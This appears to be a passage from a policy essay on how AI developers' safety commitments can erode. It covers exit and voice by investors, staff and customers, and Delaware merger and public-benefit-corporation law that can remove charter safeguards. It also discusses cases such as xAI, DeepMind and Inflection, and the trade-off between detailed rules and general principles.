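Managers notice exit because revenue falls, but they can't tell from the fall what went wrong. They can learn this through voice, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore people who have nowhere else to go. A credible threat to leave therefore makes complaints more effective. Loyalty matters because loyal members put off leaving long enough to complain.

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice. He had watched Nigeria's railways lose freight to trucks without improving. The customers who cared most about reliable service would have complained the loudest, but they were the first to switch. The government covered the railways' losses, so losing customers put little pressure on the managers.

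Exit also achieves little when rival firms share the same fault. Unhappy customers of each firm move to the others, so no firm loses many overall. Users who leave one AI company over safety may likewise move to rivals with the same safety problems.

East Germany fitted this pessimistic view for most of its forty years. Close to three million people went west before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the government later expelled some of its critics or let West Germany pay for their release. Opposition remained weaker than in Poland, where discontented people mostly had to stay.

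In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice strengthened each other. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way while their neighbours watched on West German television. Crowds in Leipzig began to chant that they were staying. Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory to explain how private emigration and public protest, which until then had mostly been alternatives, together brought down the regime. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, adds that departures can show people how widespread discontent is, but can also break up the networks that protest relies on.

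East Germany is only partly comparable to a company. Anyone who left could become a West German citizen, and a state that loses its people has little left to govern, whereas a company can advertise for replacements.

Citizens can usually vote but seldom emigrate, whereas a company's investors, staff and customers can leave fairly easily but have little say over its safety framework.

### Investors who sell

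An investor in a listed company can sell in seconds, but the sale passes the shares to somebody else and takes no cash from the company. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, consider two ways the sale might affect the company indirectly. The new owners might press it harder to behave well, but this is unlikely, because the seller probably cared more about its conduct than the buyer does. Or the share price might fall, raising the company's cost of capital (the return it must offer investors to raise money), so that some of its projects would no longer be worth pursuing.

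Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the size of this second effect from three quantities. Under standard portfolio theory, the relationship is roughly:

change in cost of capital ≈ P × (s / (1 − s)) × t × (1 − r²)

Here s is the share of all invested wealth whose owners refuse to hold the targeted companies, t is those companies' share of the market, r is the correlation between their returns and those of the rest of the market, and P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. When some investors sell, the others have to hold more of the targeted shares. If those shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, the buyers take on little new risk and need only a slightly lower price.

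Berk and van Binsbergen put s at under 2 per cent and t at about a quarter, and find that r is very high. If P is 6 percentage points and r is 0.93, for illustration, the formula gives about 0.4 of a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Their own estimate is 0.44 of a basis point. They calculate that socially conscious investors would have to own over 80 per cent of the market to make a significant difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that the effect is only 8 basis points even with a trade group's much higher figure for these investors' share of the market.

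They also found that joining or leaving the index that the largest social index fund follows had little effect on a company's share price.

Other research seems to conflict with this finding. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental, social and governance scores had higher expected returns. A score one standard deviation worse went with an expected return 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, a few conscientious investors selling their shares could not cause nearly so large a difference. Both findings could be right if investors demand higher returns from badly run companies because they fear lawsuits and new regulation. A safety lapse might then raise an AI developer's cost of capital, but mainly if investors expected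 someone to penalise the lapse.

Unlike selling shares, refusing to join a funding round denies money to the company itself. This should matter for AI developers, which have raised huge sums directly from investors. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to step in wherever a project looks profitable. Anthropic has also become less dependent on any single round. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Zvi reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need more money, and a large investor could ask for a contractual say over safety commitments in return.

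### Investors who vote

Shareholders who want a company to behave better would usually do more by keeping their shares and voting than by selling them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) shows why with a model of pollution. A company either does harm h or pays a fixed cost d to avoid it, so society gains from avoiding the harm whenever h is larger than d. Each investor or customer puts a weight λ on other people's welfare, from 0 for a purely selfish person up to 1.

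Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can prevent $50 million of harm by spending $10 million. Society would gain a net $40 million, and a shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10. If she values a dollar of other people's welfare at only a hundredth of a cent, society's gain is worth $4,000 to her, so she votes to prevent the harm. In the model, shareholder voting produces the best outcome for society as long as most shareholders care even slightly about others.

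Selling shares or boycotting a product takes much more commitment. Both work by lowering the company's market value until some managers decide that cleaning up pays. Selfish investors and customers weaken the effect by buying some of the shares and products that others give up. Only people whose λ is above a certain cutoff take part, and nobody does if the most public-spirited of them would not pay most of the clean-up cost alone. A boycott can even make society worse off by pushing a company into a change that costs more than the harm it prevents.

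The ranking of exit and voice changes if most shareholders are purely selfish. A vote then achieves nothing, while exit by a committed minority may achieve something, though usually less than society would want.

Several features of AI companies weaken the case for voting. The most serious is that shareholders may doubt that their company's restraint prevents any harm. If they expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model within months, they will think a safeguard at their own company prevents almost no harm, and even generous shareholders will vote against it. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing unilaterally.

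Founders and staff also own far more of their company than the small shareholder in the example. Someone with a 2 per cent stake would lose $200,000 from the clean option, so they would have to care much more about strangers to support it.

Shareholders also need votes that can change a company's decisions. Broccardo and colleagues assume a binding vote and note that organising one is expensive, so they expect mutual funds to do much of the organising. In the United States, 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals won majority support from shareholders in 2021, up from 3 per cent in 2016, though most such votes only advise the board. On Zvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the founders will still largely run the company through a special class of share. The listing would bring in many small, diversified shareholders, the kind of voters Broccardo and colleagues' model relies on, but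 they would have little control.

### Staff who leave

Staff are harder for a company to replace than shareholders, so losing them should hurt it more. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 after disagreements over the company's direction. Several colleagues left with him or soon after, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021.

OpenAI did not slow down, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. It had also lost some of the people best placed to object. When its directors needed allies among senior staff in November 2023, several of the most likely candidates had been running a competitor for more than two years. It is unclear whether they would have sided with the board.

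Anthropic influenced OpenAI from outside, since OpenAI's safety framework followed Anthropic's. But Anthropic also became one of the rivals that OpenAI has to keep up with. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic gained control over Anthropic's commitments, lost their say over OpenAI's, and added to the competitive pressure on both.

The departures of 2024 mostly moved safety researchers from one developer to another. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded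 another AI developer, Safe Superintelligence.

Eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that his criticism had some effect, but Altman was one of the committee's first members, and the board said in the same announcement that OpenAI had begun training its next major model.

Most people who left OpenAI said much less than Leike, partly because criticizing the company could cost them money. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

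Terms like these stop exit from leading to voice. The people who know most about a broken commitment leave without saying it was broken, and the colleagues who stay can't tell whether they left in protest or just changed jobs.

Within a week of Piper's report, Altman had apologised, and OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and had released most of them from the promise. This is probably the best example of people who had left OpenAI changing its conduct. But the rule had threatened every employee's savings, so current staff also gained from its removal. Neither group has a comparable financial stake in a capability threshold for biological weapons.

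Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. In October Anthropic wrote a similar promise into its safety policy. The board can revise that policy, so a promise in each employee's contract would protect staff better.

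Two public resignations in early 2026 do not seem to have changed any commitment. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with an open letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name any broken rule. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Her objection was much more specific than Sharma's, but Altman had already promised to amend the agreement.

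One resignation also matters less to OpenAI now that it has more than ten times the staff it had in the crisis of 2023.

### Customers who switch

Leeson argues that private clubs keep their rules because members would otherwise leave. This argument depends on members noticing when a rule is broken and caring about it. The best evidence on whether an AI company's customers do so comes from the dispute over military use in early 2026, although that dispute concerned contract terms rather than a safety framework.

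Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. That deal contained limits similar to the ones Anthropic had refused to drop, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many users thought OpenAI was taking advantage of Anthropic's punishment.

American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on the Saturday compared with the day before, against a normal daily rise of 9 per cent. Claude's American downloads rose 51 per cent, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited, like the uninstall figures, in Singh (2026), *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*. By the following week more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, Anthropic's product chief said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Boosts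 Claude's Popularity, Overtakes ChatGPT On App Stores* (2026).

The monthly figures look less dramatic for OpenAI. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from the analytics firm Apptopia, gives each chatbot's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
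| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about three percentage points in March, roughly as much as in February, before the dispute broke out. Its share had been 57 per cent in August 2025, so the decline began well before anyone organised a boycott. Claude grew faster in March, but most of its new users seem to have kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 65.8 per cent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3 per cent in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT.

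The surge also faded. According to Apptopia, Claude's monthly downloads were 57 per cent below their March high by August, and its daily users were 12.4 per cent below their June peak. People may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, just as some had arrived for unrelated reasons. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that the analytics firm Similarweb cautioned about this at the time.

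The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but that figure included people who had only shared a message. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the campaign "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". ChatGPT later had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, according to The American Bazaar.

The backlash still seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The new terms would bar intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from using its services. Employees and the press had objected as well as users, but the bad publicity apparently worked much faster than a loss of revenue would have.

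Many of the users who objected were Americans, and the amendment protected Americans from surveillance, so they were partly defending themselves. They would have less reason to boycott a company for breaking a commitment about a biological threshold, and would find the breach harder to understand.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause only days before its downloads rose sharply. Most of the new users probably either knew little about that change or thought it mattered more that the company had refused the Pentagon. A company can therefore win customers with one visible commitment while weakening another.

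The Pentagon was also a customer, and it used exit to oppose a safety limit. It began moving its work elsewhere, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October. Anthropic kept its limits. This was easier because, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, its designation as a supply-chain risk left the vast majority of its customers unaffected. A developer with one dominant customer would have found that choice much harder.

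When Anthropic's sales growth slowed to 45 per cent over three months later in 2026, Zvi attributed it mainly to users finding rival models more useful. A company that held back a better model to keep a safety commitment would risk the same kind of exit, and one month of popularity in the app stores would not make up for it.

### People who can neither leave nor vote

Outside beneficiaries have no shares to sell, no job to resign from and no subscription to cancel. If a company weakens its safeguards against biological weapons, a farmer in Peru who has never used a chatbot faces the same added danger as its customers, and he has no way to penalize the company.

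Other people can act for an outside beneficiary. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, many shareholders would vote for that person's safety even if it cost each of them a few dollars, but hardly anyone would sell their shares or give up a useful product for it. AI companies, however, give outsiders many opportunities to leave and few binding votes. A designer who wants to protect outside beneficiaries would do better to let people with little money at stake vote on weakening a commitment than to rely on customers or investors leaving.

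### When leaving helps a commitment hold

Exit can still support a commitment. It is more likely to do so under these conditions.

1. The people who leave are hard to replace, and they leave together. A dozen senior engineers who resign in the week before a release can delay it, while the same people leaving one by one over two years probably can't.
2. They say why, and name the commitment. Altiorem's *Exit versus voice*, a summary of the model, stresses that boycotts and divestment depend on being visible and on participants sticking to their decision. Non-disparagement terms therefore weaken a commitment even if nobody ever breaks it.
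3. They say what would bring them back. Hirschman regarded a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice because it carries a promise to return. Managers who expect never to win people back have less reason to restore the safeguard.
4. Enough concerned people stay behind to use the pressure. Leipzig's protesters had not emigrated, and someone still has to argue for the commitment in the meeting where executives discuss the resignations.
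5. The rival they join keeps a stricter commitment. Staff or customers who move to a company with weaker rules may punish their old one and still leave outsiders less safe.

A company can build some of these conditions into its contracts. It could agree that if it removes a named safeguard without an outside body's consent, any employee may leave within six months with all the shares they are due and complete freedom to speak, and business customers may cancel without penalty. Unlike most other protections, these rights would apply when the company revises its commitments as well as when it breaks them. Executives would also see the likely losses before they voted.

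Such a clause makes leaving easiest for the employees who care most about the safeguard, a weakness Hirschman would have recognised. The company could lose fewer of them by letting them claim the same terms without leaving. They could then criticise the revision publicly while keeping their salaries and their part in the internal debate.

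## Checking what a sale, merger, conversion or closure does to a commitment

Staff, customers and investors can object when a company decides to weaken a safeguard. But a commitment can also end as a side effect of a sale, merger or closure that had nothing to do with safety.

A state usually outlasts its constitution. France has replaced its constitution more than a dozen times since 1791 and remained the same country. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its treaty obligations, and a year later Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine accepted duties under the Soviet nuclear arms treaty with the United States. No comparable custom requires the buyer of an AI company to honour that company's published safety policy.

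### How long companies last

In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies that traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. They estimated that half of any group of listed companies disappeared from the records within about ten years. The risk of disappearing hardly depended on a company's age or industry. More companies disappeared through mergers and acquisitions than through bankruptcy.

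If the risk is constant, a typical listed company's chance of lasting t years is about 2^(−t/10), or 71 per cent for five years. A company that made a promise about a capability five years away would therefore have nearly a three in ten chance of disappearing first. This is only a rough guide for AI developers, which are not typical and were mostly private until recently.

Constitutions do not last much longer than companies, since about half of the democratic ones failed within sixteen years. But when a constitution fails, the same citizens live under the next one and can demand their old rights back. After a merger, the people who cared about a company's promise may be dealing with a new owner that never made it.

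The effect on a commitment depends on the event and on the document that contains it. The table shows the usual effect for a Delaware company.

| Event | Safety framework | Charter clause | Contract with an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody buys the shares | Stays until the new owner's directors change it | Stays, but the new owner may have the votes to remove it | Stays |
| Merger | The merged company's board decides | The merger agreement can rewrite or replace it | Passes to the merged company |
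| Sale of assets | Does not bind the buyer | Stays with the seller, which may have nothing left for it to govern | Stays with the seller unless the buyer takes it on |
| Loss of public benefit status | Stays | The public benefit purpose goes; other clauses stay | Stays |
| Closure | Ends | Ends once the company has wound up its affairs | Becomes a claim against whatever money is left |

### How a merger can get round a veto

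Suppose a company gives an outside safety body one special share, and the company's charter says that nobody may "amend, alter or repeal" the clause on capability thresholds without that body's consent. Even if the body refuses, Delaware law may still let management remove the clause.

1. The company creates a subsidiary that does no business.
2. The boards of the two companies approve a merger agreement. According to the Delaware Code, this agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter in its entirety. It can also make the subsidiary's charter, which has no safety clause, the charter of the merged company.
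3. A majority of the ordinary shareholders approve the agreement.
4. When the merger takes effect, the safety clause loses its legal force, and the special share turns into cash or some other security. The staff and the models stay where they were, and the company can keep its name.

If a company changes a commitment through a merger instead of an amendment, the safety body's right to refuse an amendment does not apply. Delaware deals with amendments in section 242 of its corporation law and with mergers in section 251. Its courts treat the two sections as independent, so a company that follows one does not also have to satisfy the other, even if the result is the same.

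The reasoning comes from *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision in a dispute over the merger of two media companies, Time and Warner. Time had bought about half of Warner's common shares and planned to merge a subsidiary into Warner. BHC owned all of one series of Warner's preferred shares, which carry special rights, such as a better claim on dividends. Warner's charter required approval from two-thirds of that series before Warner could amend, alter or repeal its charter in a way that hurt the holders. The merger would replace BHC's shares with preferred shares in Time, and Time and Warner accepted for the purposes of the case that this would harm BHC.

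The court ruled that BHC had no separate vote. It reasoned that the harm came from converting the shares, which the merger statute allowed, and that the changes to Warner's charter were minor ones that followed from the merger. The judge added that the charter's drafters must have known that a merger could convert the shares. They had dealt with mergers in another clause, which gave BHC a vote only if it would receive shares that ranked below others.

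Nine years later, better wording changed the result. In April 1998, Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the name Avatex. Xetava's charter lacked the protections that Avatex's preferred shareholders had, and those shareholders would receive common shares in place of their preferred shares. But Avatex's charter required two-thirds of one preferred series to consent to any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

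A lower court applied the Warner decision and sided with the company. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). It held that the merger would in effect repeal the old charter by leaving it without legal force. It also relied on the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, all the original companies disappear into a new one, so no original charter survives to be amended. The court reasoned that the drafters must therefore have meant to cover deals in which the charter vanished.

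Those words would also narrow the gap for a safety clause, but not close it completely. The Avatex investors accepted that they would have no vote if a merger paid them cash for their shares. That is tolerable for an investor, but a safety body's share would have no financial value, so a merger might cash it out for almost nothing. A veto over every merger would be safer, and Avatex's charter had once offered another series of shares something close to that.

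The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002) shows what happens when drafters omit the words. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested early in the credit card company Juniper. The Canadian bank CIBC later invested $145 million and gained a majority of the votes and the right to choose six of the eleven directors. In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it, on terms that would hurt the early investors.

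Juniper first considered amending its charter, but the early investors could block this, so it arranged a merger with a new subsidiary instead. The merger would cut the early investors' stake from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent, and the amount they could claim ahead of ordinary shareholders in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million. The charter gave them a vote on some mergers, but not on one with a wholly owned subsidiary.

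The day before the merger was due to take place, the court refused to stop it. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2003. The drafters wrote the charter after the Avatex decision, so they should have known which words to use. Lawyers now say that investors who lose their protections this way have been "Benchmarked", and Business Law Today warns its readers about it.

The gap extends beyond investors with preferred shares. In a 1999 case about UPS, which the Benchmark ruling discusses, the charter required a supermajority vote to change a particular right. The judge said that a merger could delete the right without that vote, because the charter did not mention mergers. A company whose charter required a two-thirds vote to change its safety thresholds but did not mention mergers would run the same risk.

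The safety body's one other argument would be that the directors acted unfairly by using a merger only to get rid of the clause. The Avatex and Benchmark courts did not rule on such claims. An AI company that needed billions for computing power could also present the merger as a condition of its next investment, as Juniper did.

### Delaware loosens its own lock

A company can also keep its legal identity but drop the purpose that supported its commitments. Delaware has made this easier since it created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* made it harder to become a public benefit corporation than to stop being one. The legislature later made both easier.

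| Period | Vote needed to become a public benefit corporation | Vote needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 90% of every class of shares, voting or not | Two-thirds of every class of shares, voting or not |
| 2015–2020 | Two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | Two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote |
| Since July 2020 | A majority, unless the charter requires more | A majority, unless the charter requires more |

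The 2015 change kept the two-thirds vote needed to give up the status but ended the veto held by classes of non-voting shares. Before then, a company that had given its employees a separate class of non-voting shares could not drop its public purpose unless two-thirds of that class approved. The 2020 change removed the two-thirds requirement, so a founder with 51 per cent of the votes can now end the status alone.

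The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) also required the two-thirds vote for a merger that would leave shareholders with shares in a company whose charter did not contain the identical public benefit. This in effect closed the Warner gap for every public benefit corporation until the legislature reopened it in 2020. A company that wants the old protection now has to write both parts into its own charter.

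Delaware's bar association proposed the changes, and the law firm WSGR welcomed them because a majority vote would make it easier for ordinary companies to take on a public purpose. The legislature also removed shareholders' right to have a court value their shares and to demand cash for them, which Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) says had often deterred companies from converting. The legislature's aim was reasonable and it did not mean to help companies escape their commitments, but the same bill made that easier too.

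Delaware's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of both houses to change the corporation law, but the legislature loosened these rules twice in seven years. Almost all the states with similar laws had a two-thirds rule in 2020, according to Goodwin, so Delaware became an exception.

While a company remains a public benefit corporation, that status helps a board that wants to refuse a buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that turning it down would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh how a buyer would affect the company's public purpose. But they do not have to refuse, and shareholders can replace them.

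### xAI's changes of status and owner

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI. The yearly assessments lapsed with it. The filing was public, but apparently few people looked, and the change became widely known only more than a year later, through a CNBC report that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises.

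In 2025 xAI bought the social network X, and a holding company then owned both. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with that group in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX became the holding company's "managing member", according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). Five months later the AI business changed its name to SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

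The public benefit purpose was already gone before any of these deals. The company's safety framework was a separate board-level policy, and nothing in such a policy obliges a new parent to keep it. California's law requires any large company that trains frontier models to have a framework, but the new owner may write a different one. xAI was among the companies that made the Seoul promises in 2024, whereas SpaceX signed the White House accord in 2026.

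Another merger may follow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Financial Times report that directors of SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, were negotiating one in November. He puts Musk's voting share at 84 per cent in SpaceX and estimates it could be about 74 per cent in a combined company. Either share would let Musk meet a two-thirds requirement by himself.

### DeepMind and a promise from the buyer

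Before Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published a list of the board's members or any account of its decisions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's years-long attempt to gain a more independent legal structure.

DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to a 2024 Time report. By 2024 Google was selling cloud and AI services to armed forces, and about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking it to stop. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles to remove the pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

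DeepMind's founders had real bargaining power until they signed the sale to Google, and then they became its employees. Because the ethics board's terms were private, outsiders could not say exactly what Google had failed to do. Anyone selling a laboratory on conditions like these should publish them and give an independent body the right to sue to enforce them.

Google still made safety commitments. In 2023 it combined DeepMind with another of its research teams to form Google DeepMind, which published a safety framework in 2024. But Google wrote that framework and can change it.

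### Inflection and the staff who moved

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, an AI developer, and most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Microsoft did not buy the company, so Inflection kept its charter, its status as a public benefit corporation and its published policy on frontier safety.

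Inflection did not have to breach or revise its commitments, but they no longer governed the people they were written for. The company turned to selling AI services to businesses, while its former researchers built models at Microsoft. Microsoft published its own safety framework in February 2025, eleven months after hiring them. Inflection joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although most of the team that might have built a dangerous model had left.

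Britain's competition authority later decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together count as a merger. It cleared the deal because its task was to protect competition, not Inflection's promises. A charter could use the same broad definition to protect a company's commitments. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the AI developers Adept and Character.AI later in 2024, so designers should expect more of them.

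### Clauses to look for

Anyone judging a proposed protection can check whether the charter or a contract contains the following terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds its power through a special class of stock, so the definition of that class matters.

1. **Mergers.** A named outside body must consent to any merger or consolidation, including one with a subsidiary, whichever company survives. It must also consent to any change to the protected terms "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and nobody may redeem or cash out its share.
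2. **Public benefit status.** The charter sets its own supermajority for leaving the status, requires the outside body's consent, and applies both rules to mergers.
3. **Successors.** The company may not complete a sale until the buyer has signed the same promise to the same outside body. The buyer must demand this of any later buyer.
4. **Asset sales.** The clause names sales, exclusive licences and transfers to affiliates separately. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Hariton v. Arco Elec., Inc* (1963), a company had sold everything it owned for the buyer's shares and then dissolved. The result was much like a merger, but the court refused to apply the merger rules. A veto over mergers might therefore not cover such a sale.
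5. **Model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The clause should cover every transfer of them, including as security for a loan, since a lender could end up owning them. The recipient should have to accept the same safeguards and the same outside tests.
6. **Moved staff.** If another company hires, say, a third of the technical staff within six months and also licenses the models, the clause treats this as a sale. The licence then takes effect only if the new employer adopts the commitment.
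7. **Closure.** The company sets money aside in advance for an independent custodian, who either deletes the weights or keeps them secure. Delaware keeps a dissolved company in legal existence for three years so that it can settle claims, but a promise about the weights may need to last much longer.

The clause on moved staff works only if the new employer wants the licence. If it hires the researchers and does without the old models, the former employer has nothing to withhold. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. There are good reasons for that rule, including that it lets a researcher leave a reckless company for a careful one.

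Bankruptcy can defeat even a careful contract. American law lets a bankrupt company abandon many of its continuing contracts with the court's approval, leaving the other party with a claim for money. An outside body that lost a veto over dangerous models would struggle to value that loss in money. The court can also often approve the sale of assets free of other people's claims, and its main concern is to repay creditors.

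A clause also cannot recall weights that the company has released for anyone to download. Thousands of people may hold copies by the time the company closes, and none of them signed an agreement with the outside body.

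## Choosing between detailed rules and general principles

A safety clause that survives a merger can still become useless if its wording no longer fits the company's models. Outsiders can easily tell when a company breaks a detailed rule, such as a maximum score on a named test, but within a year or two the test may measure the wrong thing. A general principle, such as a promise not to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, can stay relevant for decades. But somebody has to decide what "unacceptable" means, and in a company that is usually management.

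Constitutions become outdated in the same way. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton point out in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and the telegraph.

### The cost of deciding in advance

The best-known economic account of this choice, Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats it as a question of timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or an official decides the content of a standard (Kaplow's word for a general principle) afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

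A rule takes more work to write, because its drafters have to foresee the situations it will cover, but each later case is cheaper to decide. It is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often. In a simplified form, a rule is cheaper when:

F < n × (s − r)

Here F is the extra cost of working out the rule in advance, n is the number of cases decided under it before it goes out of date, and s and r are the costs of deciding one case under a standard and under a rule.

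Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $2 million in expert work to set a sound capability threshold. Applying the threshold to a new model costs $100,000, while judging a model from scratch under a principle costs $500,000. The threshold saves $400,000 per model, so the company recovers the cost of setting it after five releases. If the threshold goes out of date after three, the principle is cheaper.

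The calculation changes if the people applying the principle are biased. If executives who judge their own models lean towards release, and this adds an expected $1 million of harm to other people each time, the harm the threshold prevents covers its cost by the second release. This assumes the company sets the threshold before anyone knows which product it will delay.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be simple, and a standard can list many factors to weigh. An AI company could therefore set its thresholds later and still specify now who will set them, by what date and on what evidence.

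### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. On average they lasted 17 years. About half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent were likely to reach 50.

They expected three things to help a constitution last.

- **Flexibility**, meaning that people can amend the text or courts can reinterpret it, had the clearest effect. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of reaching 50, against 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review laws against them.
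- **Inclusion**, meaning that the public takes part in writing or approving the text, helped in democracies when voters or an elected convention ratified it. Ratification made no such difference under dictators.
- **Brevity** did not help. They had expected long, specific texts to adapt badly, but longer constitutions lasted slightly longer.

In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they list specificity among the features that can help a constitution endure.

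For a safety commitment, the figure of 70 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures how long the whole document lasts, not how long each clause does. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could run again. These cases count as successes for flexibility because the constitutions survived, even though their term limits were changed. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, the correlation between the versions before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, but a text that changes this little can still lose the clause that matters most to some people.

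Abandoning a constitution can be worse than amending it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. A company that could not amend its safety framework might similarly abandon all of it, including the parts it was willing to keep.

### Long constitutions, income and corruption

The political scientists George Tsebelis and Dominic Nardi are much more critical of detail. In *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution* (2014), they compared the constitutions of OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Longer constitutions were harder to amend, yet countries amended them more often. Politicians are unlikely to assemble a large majority to change a harmless clause, so Tsebelis and Nardi concluded that long constitutions must be doing real damage. Countries with longer constitutions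 also had lower incomes and more corruption.

Tsebelis has since repeated the analysis with better data in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*. He estimates how often each country would amend its constitution, given how difficult its amendment procedure is, and subtracts that from how often it actually does. Across 100 democracies, countries with longer constitutions made more of these unexpected amendments. But length explained only about 8 per cent of the variation, and the link was not statistically significant among the 33 OECD countries in the sample.

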